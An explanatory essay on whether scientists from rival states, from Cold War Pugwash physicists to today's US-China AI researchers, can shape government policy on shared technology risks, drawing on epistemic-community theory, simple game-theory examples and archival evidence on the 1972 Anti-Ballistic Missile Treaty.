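# Can researchers from rival countries build shared solutions to global technology risks?

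## What expert networks between rival states are, and what is claimed for them

Scientists, engineers and other specialists sometimes keep meeting, publishing together and drafting joint proposals while their governments treat each other as adversaries. American and Soviet physicists did this for much of the Cold War, and American and Chinese researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) do it now. This attracts interest because some dangers from technology, above all nuclear war, threaten both sides, and because experts can often talk when diplomats cannot. It is much less clear whether these talks change what governments do.

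In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, a 2023 article in the magazine Noema, Gabbott gave a fairly typical statement of the hopeful view, writing that there are precedents for "epistemic communities from feuding nations agreeing on shared solutions" to global risks. (An epistemic community is, roughly, a network of experts who see a problem and its remedy the same way.) Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge researcher on AI governance, gave Gabbott the example of the Pugwash Conferences, a series of scientists' meetings that began in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Ó hÉigeartaigh said American and Soviet scientists were "sharing perspectives all the way through", even when trust between their governments seemed very far away. As present-day evidence, Gabbott cited Stanford University's 2022 AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, which reported that researchers in the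 United States and China wrote more AI papers together than researchers in any other two countries. Gabbott took this as a sign that they are keen to cooperate, but added that the joint work had declined as tension rose.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's remark is more cautious than the sentence it supports, because sharing perspectives is much less than agreeing on solutions. The co-authorship evidence has a similar gap. Writing a paper on image recognition together shows that two people can work together, but it may show nothing about whether they would accept common limits on AI.

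Gabbott was reporting on *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, an academic paper from Cambridge and Beijing by ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020). They argued that people often underestimate how much misunderstandings, as opposed to real disagreements, undermine trust between cultures. They also argued that groups can settle practical questions while still differing over abstract values, and they gave academia a "key role" in finding out where. Their modest recommendations were to translate important documents, exchange researchers and set up research on cross-cultural topics. The paper drew on a July 2019 workshop where several participants described events about Chinese AI progress whose organisers had excluded Chinese participants. These accounts are decent evidence that contact was poor, but weaker evidence that better contact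 would lead to common rules. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues themselves warned that even if experts agree on a framework, putting it into practice against the most powerful states and companies will be "far from straightforward".

Others claim much more. In March 2024 Chinese and Western AI researchers met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings about catastrophic risks from AI. According to Silicon UK, a technology news site, they declared that in the Cold War "international scientific and governmental co-ordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". This gives scientists part of the credit for preventing nuclear war, without separating their contribution from that of diplomats. Scientific American's *We Need Scientific Brainstorming about Shared Global Dangers* also presents scientific cooperation as key to dealing with nuclear weapons, pandemics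 and the misuse of AI, and refers to Pugwash.

### What makes a group an epistemic community

The sociologist Burkart Holzner first used the term in 1968, according to Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, and the political scientist Ernst Haas brought it into the study of international relations. The definition that most scholars now use is from Ernst's son Peter. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal International Organization, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge there that bears on policy. Its members may come from several disciplines. What they have in common is:

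1. Values, which give them a reason to act. Arms control experts might all hold that avoiding nuclear war matters more than winning an arms race.
2. Causal beliefs, meaning an account of what produces the problem and therefore of which policies would lead to which results. An example is the belief that missile defences on one side provoke more missiles on the other.
3. Standards of proof, or criteria that the members themselves accept for weighing and validating knowledge.
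4. A policy aim, which Haas called a "common policy enterprise": a set of problems to which they apply their skills, presumably because they think that human welfare will gain.

A group that lacks one or two of these features is a different kind of group. A lobby has common interests and often common values, but no causal beliefs that it would give up if the evidence contradicted them. Haas proposed a practical test based on this difference. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. In the whaling dispute studied in the special issue, whale biologists were the epistemic community, the managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest group, and environmentalists were a lobbying coalition. In Cross's account, an advocacy network draws its influence from its members' shared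 ideals, while an epistemic community draws its influence from professional knowledge. A scientific discipline has the knowledge and methods but lacks the common values and the policy aim. In Haas's example, economists as a whole are a profession, while Keynesians, who share a theory and a programme, may be an epistemic community.

Many groups described as epistemic communities may not meet the definition, which requires more than experts meeting. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, launched AIR Net, a research network on AI governance. Its founding statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), sets out many shared values: researchers should warn of ethical risks, advise on policy and listen to the public. It makes no specific causal claim about what makes AI dangerous and proposes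 no particular policy. The membership is also lopsided, with 22 of the 30 expert members working at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong and none from an American university or AI company. Such a network could grow into an epistemic community that spans a rivalry, but its founding documents do not show that it is one yet.

An epistemic community does not have to cross borders to matter. Haas allowed for national ones, whose ideas may spread later through conferences, journals and joint research. Probably the best-known security case in this literature is the political scientist Emanuel Adler's study of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which is about a community of arms control experts inside the United States. Cross stresses that this community shaped international policy even though it was domestic. A treaty that reflects experts' ideas therefore does not prove that experts from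 both sides developed those ideas together. Cross adds that influence comes in degrees and suggests, as a hypothesis, that more cohesive communities have more of it.

### Official and unofficial channels

Diplomats sort talks between countries into "tracks" according to who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments. In May 2026, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported.

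Track 1.5 meetings bring together outside experts and officials, with the officials attending in a personal capacity. The China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue worked this way from 2004 to 2019. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that runs many such meetings, think-tank experts and retired officials met there with serving officials and military officers. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the US Institute of Peace (USIP), explains that speaking privately lets officials go beyond their government's talking points or float an idea to see how the other side reacts.

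Track II dialogues exclude serving officials. Participants usually know their governments' positions well but need not defend them. NTI's own example of a Track II dialogue between rivals is the U.S.-Russia Cyber-Nuclear Weapons Dialogue, in which nuclear policy and cybersecurity experts from the two countries look for ways to reduce the danger that hacking poses to nuclear weapons.

A single meeting can move between tracks. At the 2024 Beijing dialogue, the scientists first drew up a list of "red lines" that AI systems should never cross. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that on the second day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm. USIP calls this step "transfer", and its experts count it among the marks of the more successful unofficial talks. Transfer can also take the form of a confidential memo, a briefing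 or a newspaper article. Expressing enthusiasm in a meeting doesn't commit officials to anything, however, and a host government has reasons to be polite.

Some of the apparent growth in unofficial diplomacy may be relabelling. Johnny Walsh, one of the USIP experts, remarked that many gatherings that have always taken place, such as academic exchanges, are now called Track II. No single measure of success fits all of these dialogues, because some aim only at better relationships and others at a draft agreement. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), an evidence review for USIP, therefore aims to match forms of dialogue to circumstances.

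### Risks that one state cannot remove

Global technology risks are dangers from technology that could do severe harm far outside the country where they start. The three that matter most for the two rivalries are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens (viruses or bacteria altered to be more harmful) and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time).

A state that scraps its own nuclear missiles still faces its rival's, and a state with strict laboratory rules can still suffer an epidemic that began in a careless laboratory abroad. Similarly, a government can restrain the AI companies on its own territory, but attackers can still use a model from somewhere else. In a statement that appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, scientists at the 2024 Venice dialogue called AI safety a "global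 public good". A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it, which tempts each state to leave the cost to others. Competition makes this worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues warned that states and companies in a race may spend too little on safety, and that automated weapons could escalate a conflict faster than people can make judgements.

The common interest is clearest when the danger comes from a third party. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the scientists at the fifth dialogue, in London, asked states to recognise a common threat from the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, similarly said the 2026 government talks were meant to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". When a technology gives one rival an advantage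 over the other, the rivals still have an interest in restraint, but they also have a strong interest in defecting.

### Four stages, from contact to compliance

An expert network can do well at one stage and badly at the next, so it helps to assess four stages separately: contact (experts meet and work together), agreement (they reach a shared view), adoption (governments act on it) and compliance (governments keep to it).

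Experts can agree on a proposal that their governments don't adopt, and a government can adopt a proposal without complying with it. Suppose that two rival states, Norland and Sudland, both have companies that make DNA to order. Virologists from the two countries meet every spring, and after three years they agree on a list of dangerous sequences that no company should make without checking the customer. Norland's parliament turns the list into law. Sudland's health ministry thanks its virologists but shelves the proposal because the trade ministry fears losing orders. Five years later, after a laboratory accident, Sudland passes the law too, but then secretly exempts an army institute.

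The accident might have led Sudland to pass a similar law even without any virologists. Experts' counterfactual influence is the difference between what governments did and what they would have done without the experts, and counting meetings or signatures cannot measure it.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different stages, and each has its own way of misleading.

| Stage | Evidence that bears on it | How it can mislead |
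|---|---|---|
| Contact | Attendance lists, counts of co-authored papers, surveys of scientists, studies of joint research after a political rupture | The joint work may have nothing to do with the risk |
| Agreement | Joint statements and reports, surveys of experts on both sides | Organisers choose whom to invite, and vague wording can hide a dispute |
| Adoption | Archives, memoirs, laws and treaties set beside the experts' earlier proposals | Participants may overstate their part, and governments might have acted anyway |
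| Compliance | Inspections, monitoring data, intelligence | Undetected cheating looks like compliance |

Technical demonstrations, in which scientists from both sides test a monitoring method together, can show that verification (one state's technical checks on whether another keeps an agreement) is possible, but not that anyone complied. To judge whether outcomes would have been different without the experts, it helps most to compare places or problems where experts were active with others where they were not.

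Ó hÉigeartaigh's remark about Pugwash and the figures on joint papers concern the contact stage, and Gabbott's sentence about shared solutions concerns agreement. The Beijing scientists' claim about thermonuclear catastrophe requires all four stages and an outcome that would not have happened without the network.

### Dates of the two rivalries

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists issued a manifesto against nuclear war. It led to the first Pugwash meeting in 1957, attended by twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the two countries close to war. Official arms control followed: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, then in 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Biological Weapons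 Convention. Relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. They improved after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and in 1987 the two sides agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

The United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979, and Wagner (2025) dates their Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement to the same year. Scientific ties grew for decades. But by 2018, according to Gabbott, the first Trump administration was seriously debating a complete ban on student visas for Chinese nationals, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. According to The Straits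 Times, little further cooperation followed until the two governments agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI.

In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called more generally for AI to "remain under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little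 results*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips.

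## Theory: how expert agreement could change what states do, and why it may not

A government that knows what it wants and how to get it has little reason to listen to outside experts, except to have them endorse its decision. Theories of expert influence therefore start with governments that are unsure what they want or how to get it.

### Four steps from uncertainty to institutions

The 1992 essay in which Haas defined epistemic communities also proposed a way for them to change policy. The argument has roughly four steps:

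1. Leaders face uncertainty. The success of their policy may depend heavily on what other states do, or an action may have many consequences that nobody can fully estimate. Avoiding nuclear war involves both problems. Leaders often don't notice how little they understand until a crisis or a failed policy shows them.
2. Experts interpret the problem. They explain how some physical or social process works and what would probably follow from each course of action.
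3. Leaders redefine their interests. Experts may tell a government outright what its interest is, or point out a feature of the problem from which the government works it out. Leaders who have changed their minds may then persuade other states.
4. The experts' views settle into institutions. Experts take posts in ministries, advisory bodies and international secretariats, and the policy becomes routine. Cooperation can then continue even after the balance of power that first produced it has changed.

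Cholera illustrates the first three steps. As Cross recounts, scientists long disagreed about whether a microbe or foul vapours caused the disease. Once they settled the question in the late 1890s, governments could adopt international sanitary guidelines for the first time. The governments' basic goals need not have changed, because a ministry that wants healthy citizens and open ports will favour different border measures depending on whether it blames vapours or microbes.

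In terms of the four stages of evidence, this chain leads from expert agreement to government adoption. Only the last step is relevant to compliance.

Any step in this chain can fail. Haas himself noted that leaders may consult experts to support a decision they have already made, to share the blame, or to have an excuse to wait. He thought experts consulted for these reasons sometimes get their way anyway, but a historian can't tell from the experts' memos alone which of these things happened. The theory is also about how experts influence states, so it applies just as well to a consensus that turns out to be wrong.

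Haas and Cross disagree about how much crises matter. Haas expected leaders to look for new advice mainly after a shock. Cross replies that international politics is normally uncertain, and that being consulted after a crisis is not the same as having influence. Experts may need to have built their reputations years before an emergency for leaders to listen to them during it.

### Ideas that compete and spread

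Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, described expert influence as a kind of evolution. Experts produce new ideas (innovation), politicians pick some of them (selection), and the chosen ideas spread to other countries (diffusion). Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, added that the ideas last mainly through the institutions that experts help create.

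Nuclear strategy fits this account well because no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war. Leaders had to base their expectations on theories and models, and the experts offered incompatible ones. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that from then on the main purpose of armed forces must be to avert wars. That year William Borden described nuclear weapons as usable in a war that one side could win.

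Adler studied American arms control experts whose ideas went through all three stages. The experts developed the ideas at home, the American government chose them as the basis for negotiations, and they then spread to the Soviet Union and into the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The experts were a loose community of several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals.

In this version, contact between rivals is mainly a way to spread ideas. Selection also makes it harder to credit experts with a change in policy, because a government may choose the theory that best suits its budget or its generals. Without that theory, it might have found another to justify much the same policy.

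### What experts would have to change: an example with numbers

Suppose the governments of Norland and Sudland, the invented rivals whose virologists met every spring, must each decide whether to develop a virus as a weapon. Each government rates the outcome for itself at 4 if neither develops the weapon, 2 if both do, 5 if only it does, and 0 if only its rival does.

| Norland's choice | Norland's score if Sudland restrains itself | Norland's score if Sudland races |
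|---|---|---|
| Restrain itself | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 (3 after the experts' correction) | 2 |

At first, Norland does better by racing whether or not Sudland races. Racing earns it 5 instead of 4 if Sudland holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if Sudland races. The same is true for Sudland, so both race and score 2, although both would have scored 4 if they had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

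Now the virologists show that the virus would soon spread back to the attacker's own population, so that racing alone is worth only 3. If Norland expects restraint from Sudland, it now prefers restraint too (4 beats 3). If it expects Sudland to race, it still prefers to race (2 beats 0). Everything depends on p, the probability that Sudland restrains itself, as Norland sees it:

- Restraint is worth 4p on average.
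- Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which comes to p + 2.
- Restraint pays if 4p is at least p + 2, which means that p must be at least two-thirds.

A government that is 60% confident in its rival would therefore still race, even though joint restraint is now the best outcome for both.

The experts therefore have to correct the governments' beliefs about payoffs and raise trust (p). The first task is the kind of work Haas described. The second fits his theory less well, because he explicitly excluded guesses about other people's intentions from the information leaders need from experts.

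Convincing one government also isn't enough. If Sudland's leaders still believe that racing alone is worth 5, they will race, and if Norland's leaders know this, they will race as well. This is probably the best theoretical reason for experts to meet across a rivalry when each side has good scientists at home. When both delegations endorse the same finding, each government learns something about the advice the other is getting, but not whether the other believes it.

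Verification can make the second task easier. Suppose monitoring would expose a secret programme early enough for the victim to respond, so that showing restraint when the rival does not is worth 1 instead of 0. The level of trust Norland needs then falls from two-thirds to one-half.

Both tasks fail if racing alone really is worth 5, perhaps because the attacker has a vaccine for its own people. Restraint would then match or beat racing only if 4p were at least 5p + 2(1 − p). That requires p to be at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even if Norland trusts Sudland completely, it gains a point by cheating. Honest experts have no mistake to correct in this case. If the government had underestimated the gain from racing alone, experts could even start a race by telling it the truth.

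Haas mentions a somewhat similar case in trade. In negotiations over international commodity agreements, new knowledge led to a consensus that cooperation would not bring joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed. Expert agreement can therefore weaken the case for cooperation, so whether it counts as progress depends on what the experts agreed on.

Restraint can survive a true payoff of 5 if the states face the same choice every year. If each would answer a single act of cheating by racing forever, a cheat gains one point once and loses two points in every later year. Restraint is then in each state's interest as long as governments value each year at least a third as much as the year before. This fails if the victim is slow to notice the cheating or if the weapon settles the contest in the first year.

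### The realist objection

Structural realists think the distribution of power explains most of what states do, because no world government can protect states from each other. A realist could accept the virologists' finding and still predict a race, because rivals care about who is ahead.

A little of this concern is enough to make Norland race. Suppose that Norland counts every point Sudland gets as a loss of half a point to itself. Joint restraint is then worth 4 − 2 = 2 to Norland, while racing alone is worth 3, so racing is again its better choice whatever Sudland does. Any loss above a quarter of a point for each point Sudland gets has the same effect. Norland races even though the experts were right about the virus, because its government also cares how much Sudland gains.

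Haas conceded a lot to this view. He wrote that the distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow the preferences of expert networks. He also reported that earlier studies had found only slight and passing effects of scientists on American policy, and that governments had guarded their autonomy in technical fields as closely as in security. In the same special issue, John Ikenberry studied the economic settlement after the Second World War and found that expert agreement was possible only in areas away from the main political fights.

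Haas replies that power still leaves governments some room to choose, and that theories of power mostly don't cover the content of agreements. The balance of power between two superpowers may explain why they wanted a treaty, but it doesn't obviously explain why they limited missile defences in particular. Adler and Haas end up treating power as something ideas need, because new forms of cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped create.

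This reply seems fair, but it narrows the claim. Experts may have very little room to influence states where a weapon would give one side a lasting lead. They presumably have much more where neither side can gain from the danger, as with an accidental leak from a laboratory.

In a related objection that Cross discusses, the political scientist Ronald Krebs argued that leaders may ask experts about technical details, such as the effects of pollution, but seldom rely on them for the basic questions of international politics. Cross answers that many epistemic communities work inside governments, where they have direct access to decisions. But when the governments are rivals, an official adviser is usually less free than a professor to agree with the other side.

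### The bargaining objection

Another critic, Sebenius (1992), objected in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* to treating cooperation as a yes-or-no matter. States usually have to choose among several possible agreements, some of which suit one side better, and they may settle on one that leaves both worse off than another would have.

Suppose that Norland and Sudland could sign either of two treaties. Treaty A puts most of the inspections in Sudland and is worth 4.5 to Norland and 3 to Sudland. Treaty B puts most of them in Norland and is worth 3 to Norland and 4.5 to Sudland. Without a treaty each gets 2, so both treaties are in the zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. If Norland's leaders wrongly believe that they would get 3.5 without a treaty, they will reject B. If experts correct this mistake, the leaders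 will prefer B to no treaty. But expertise in virology can't settle the choice between A and B, which depends on threats, patience and favours on other issues.

Sebenius complained that the epistemic communities approach contains practically no theory of bargaining. He suggested treating such a community as a natural coalition of "believers" that tries to grow into a winning coalition. In *Epistemic Communities*, a literature review, Dunlop (2011) infers from this that experts may reach their full influence only with help from groups that are better at politics.

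Sebenius is probably right about this, and his criticism is friendlier than the realist one. He credits the approach with helping to explain where negotiators' interests come from, which bargaining models tend to take as given. But working with allies also carries a risk. Cross warns that experts lose authority when officials suspect that their goals come from something other than their knowledge.

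### Did researchers study only the successes?

Governments need technical advice to write a treaty, so a researcher who starts with a treaty and looks for experts who were involved will nearly always find some. Their involvement doesn't show that they changed what the governments did.

The literature gives some grounds for this worry. Dunlop found 638 articles, chapters and books that cited Haas's essay, but very few identified an actual community by his four criteria. Most used the term for any experts who give advice. Cross notes that most studies examine a single case. Anthony Zito, who studied acid rain policy in the European Union, admitted that he deliberately chose an easy test.

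Some scholars did look at failures. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American and Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, examines how a network of scientists and strategists supported joint programmes, many of which eventually faltered. Haas had proposed a remedy from the start. He wanted researchers to compare places with and without an active community, and to look at policy before, during and after the community was active. The design is good, but few people have used it.

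Studying only successes also hides cases in which experts deepen a dispute. Dunlop's own research on growth hormones for livestock found that expert groups in the United States and the European Union interpreted the same evidence differently, and that governments used this disagreement to justify their different policies. She also describes a survey by Mitchell and colleagues, which found that political values and national context both affected the policy preferences of nuclear scientists in the United States and EU countries. Most of these countries were allies, so scientists from rival states would probably differ at least as much.

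### Why some expert groups have more influence

Cross answers many of these criticisms with the hypothesis that more cohesive communities have more influence. On this view, officials tend to respect a considered consensus among the people best placed to know. Cohesion comes from professionalism, which Cross proposes to measure by how members were selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, which professional norms they share, and whether they have a common culture. A community does not need to score highly on all four.

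Cross's examples come from the European Union, where senior military officials sometimes receive instructions from home that conflict with a consensus their group has already reached. Some then send a deputy to the meeting in their place to read out the instructions, so that they don't have to oppose their colleagues in person.

This gives contact a clearer purpose than it has in Haas's theory, since Cross expects frequent face-to-face meetings, particularly small informal ones, to build the ties that later help members compromise. But the theory may not apply to a pair of nuclear rivals. EU officials work for allied governments and see each other all the time, while a hostile government can decide who travels and may send people chosen mainly for their loyalty. Adler's arms controllers also fit the theory poorly, because they had considerable influence despite their factions. There is a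 risk of circular reasoning too, since a group that got its way can easily look more united in hindsight than it was.

### The paradox of state strength

The experts' influence also depends on the kind of government they are trying to reach. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, argued that outsiders can reach the leaders of a closed, authoritarian state only through the few people who have access to them, but that if those leaders accept a proposal, they can make the whole state carry it out. In an open state, almost anybody can promote an idea or block one.

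Evangelista's evidence comes from one country before and after its political system changed. In the 1980s, an international community of disarmament supporters had considerable success influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. As the Soviet system opened up after 1989, the same kinds of people were freer to promote their policies but less able to get the government to implement them.

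Evangelista's companion chapter, *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia*, opens with a remark by a former Soviet foreign minister that helps to explain this. The minister said that people carry out orders from above only if common interests or "bonds of obedience and fear" tie them to the centre. Once those ties weaken, winning over the leader achieves much less.

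According to Cross, Zito found a similar trade-off in the European Union, where experts can introduce an idea at many points but somebody can also block it at many points.

A comparison over time holds the country constant, but much else changed in the Soviet Union after 1989, including the economy and the perceived threat from the West. Evangelista planned a wider test that would compare issues with and without such activists, and times when leaders were more or less open to change. His book *Unarmed Forces* follows the activists' effect on Soviet and Russian policy from the 1950s to the mid-1990s. The argument also seems to imply that if a closed state can adopt a proposal quickly because few people can object, it can probably drop the proposal quickly for the same reason.

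### Predictions that evidence can test

These theories lead to different expectations, and historians and social scientists can check most of them:

1. If experts change minds, officials' beliefs about the consequences of a policy should shift after the advice reaches them and before the policy changes. If experts only provide cover, officials should have settled on the policy first.
2. Governments with an active expert community should act earlier than similar governments without one, or act differently. If power explains everything, there should be no such difference.
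3. Expert agreement should produce restraint mainly where racing alone is worth less than leaders had thought. Where a technology gives a real and lasting lead, even unanimous experts should usually fail.
4. Where fear of cheating is the main obstacle, a working method of verification should achieve more than another joint statement.
5. Closed governments should adopt experts' proposals rarely but quickly, through a handful of advisers. Open governments should hear many proposals and adopt them slowly, if at all.
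6. Among expert groups with similar access and similar stakes, the more cohesive ones should have more influence. To test this fairly, researchers need to measure cohesion before they know the outcome.
7. If expert ideas have settled into institutions, cooperation should continue for some time after the balance of power shifts. Realists would expect governments to abandon it once it no longer suits the stronger side.

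## Archives and memoirs: the Pugwash Conferences and the treaty limiting missile defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is probably the best-known case in which scientists from rival states may have changed what their governments did. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against nuclear missiles. Each could protect two areas, its capital and one field of missile launchers, until the two governments cut this to one area each in 1974. According to the usual account, American scientists at the Pugwash Conferences and smaller meetings that grew out of them convinced Soviet scientists that missile defences were dangerous, and the Soviet scientists then convinced their leaders. There is much better evidence that the Americans persuaded the Soviet scientists than that those scientists persuaded their leaders.

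### Who paid for Pugwash and who watched it

The Canadian-American industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first conference in 1957 and hosted it at his lodge in the village of Pugwash. At the time, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other occasion to discuss nuclear policy together, and few had met. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born scientist who had settled in Britain, led the organisation for decades and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it.

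Participants were supposed to attend as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. But the Soviet government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda, decided which scientists could go, and tried with mixed success to dictate what they said. One of the Soviet attendees worked for the KGB, the security service. A chapter by Fabian Lüscher in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020) describes the early Soviet members as having "overlapping loyalties". They could lose their places if they contradicted their government too openly, but Western colleagues would stop taking them seriously if they only repeated its line.

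The American government interfered too, though less. According to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), American members kept in close contact with the White House at times, partly to show their foreign colleagues that they were worth talking to. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade some of the government's arms control advisers to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Critics in the United States called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism.

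State control makes it harder to know whether a Soviet delegate was giving a personal opinion. But it may also have helped the Americans' ideas reach the Soviet government, because a state that monitors a meeting hears what people say there.

### The argument against missile defences

The American scientists had two reasons for wanting to limit missile defences. A simplified example can show them. Suppose that Norland and Sudland, the invented rivals from earlier sections, have 200 nuclear missiles each. Either could destroy 100 of the other's missiles on the ground in a surprise attack. Each thinks that 100 missiles landing on its cities would be an unbearable loss. Neither attacks, because the victim would still have 100 missiles to fire back.

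If both countries now build city defences that can stop 100 missiles, a full attack by 200 missiles will still get 100 through. But the defences can stop all 100 missiles that a victim has left after a surprise attack. A state that strikes first can therefore escape punishment, and in a crisis each government has to worry that the other knows this.

Norland can restore its deterrent by building 100 more missiles. If it has 300 and loses 100 on the ground and 100 to the defences, 100 still land. But Sudland then faces 50% more missiles, cannot be sure what they are for, and builds more as well. The defences therefore create an incentive to strike first and also feed the arms race.

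Missile defences can speed up an arms race even if they hardly work, because military planners prepare for the worst. In May 1966 Spurgeon Keeny, of the US National Security Council staff, wrote that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm the Soviet system around Moscow. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) adds that the system could deal with only six or seven incoming missiles. The American air force still planned heavy nuclear strikes on it. The United States was also developing missiles that carried several warheads. George Rathjens, an American arms control expert, told Soviet scientists in 1967 that these were a response to Soviet defences and perhaps an overreaction, according to the minutes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967).

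Japanese members of Pugwash wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, so they disliked reasoning that assumed both sides would keep enough of them to destroy each other. Evangelista and colleagues point out that Soviet members did not accept the reasoning at first either. The Soviet armed forces still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so a warning that defences give an advantage to whoever strikes first would have been unfamiliar in Moscow.

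### Did the Soviet scientists change their minds?

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista makes the most detailed case for the scientists' influence, using Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers from both countries. In his account, American scientists worked out the argument against missile defences, Soviet scientists accepted it and took it to their leaders, and those leaders agreed to the treaty because of it.

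The Americans had reached their view at home before they put it to the Soviet members of Pugwash in early 1964, so the rivals did not invent the solution together. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who headed the Soviet group, was deeply sceptical that January. He then met American scientists informally several times, and later that year two Americans who knew his earlier opinion found him more sympathetic. *Arms Control Physics*, a 1989 article in Physics Today, credits Millionshchikov and the physicist Lev Artsimovich with helping to persuade their government after the 1964 talks.

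Some Soviet citizens who never went to Pugwash also turned against missile defences after reading American articles and thinking it through themselves. Millionshchikov might eventually have done the same. But American articles mostly discussed American interests. In person, the Americans could explain why limits would suit the Soviet Union, answer objections, and try again when the first attempt failed.

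Much of this persuasion happened outside the main conferences. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, argues that the scientists needed smaller, more effective meetings than Pugwash could offer. Participants in the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow proposed a separate group of Americans and Soviets. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*, efforts to organise the group began in 1961, the Ford Foundation funded it from 1963, and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty chaired the American side until 1975.

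Even this small group met only when the Soviet leadership allowed it. The National Security Council's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967), a declassified intelligence report, says that Millionshchikov tried to arrange a meeting in late 1966 but could not get clearance, which he blamed on the Vietnam War. A Soviet colleague told the Americans in 1967 that approval had finally come "from the top". Millionshchikov wanted no publicity because he feared China would use the meeting for anti-Soviet propaganda.

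### The Moscow meeting of December 1967

Seven Americans and about ten Soviet participants met in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. One of the Americans was Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, who would be President Nixon's national security adviser when the treaty was signed. The minutes are probably the best single piece of evidence on what the Soviet scientists thought, and they are somewhat hard to reconcile with the story that Millionshchikov was persuaded in 1964.

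Millionshchikov recalled that when the American Jack Ruina proposed a ban on missile defences in 1964, the Soviet side had not even thought it necessary to analyse the idea. Now the Soviet hosts themselves put on the agenda ways of reducing these defences and "keeping them thin".

But in Millionshchikov's view, the Americans, not the Soviets, had changed their position. Soviet scientists had always said that any limits must cover offensive and defensive weapons together, while the Americans had wanted to deal with defences alone. In the paper they brought to Moscow, the Americans accepted the Soviet approach. Millionshchikov said he was very satisfied with the shift. He also explained that in 1964 the Soviet side could not have proposed a ban on defences alone to its own public, because the destruction of the Second World War was still so vivid.

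Several of his colleagues still rejected parts of the American argument. Alexander Shchukin, an academician, argued at length that improving one's defences was perfectly moral. Anatoly Blagonravov, another academician, conceded that defences might lead the other side to build more missiles, but denied that they were the reason missiles were becoming more accurate and reliable. Artsimovich said that the Soviets didn't distinguish between thin and thick defences, although the Americans thought everything depended on the distinction.

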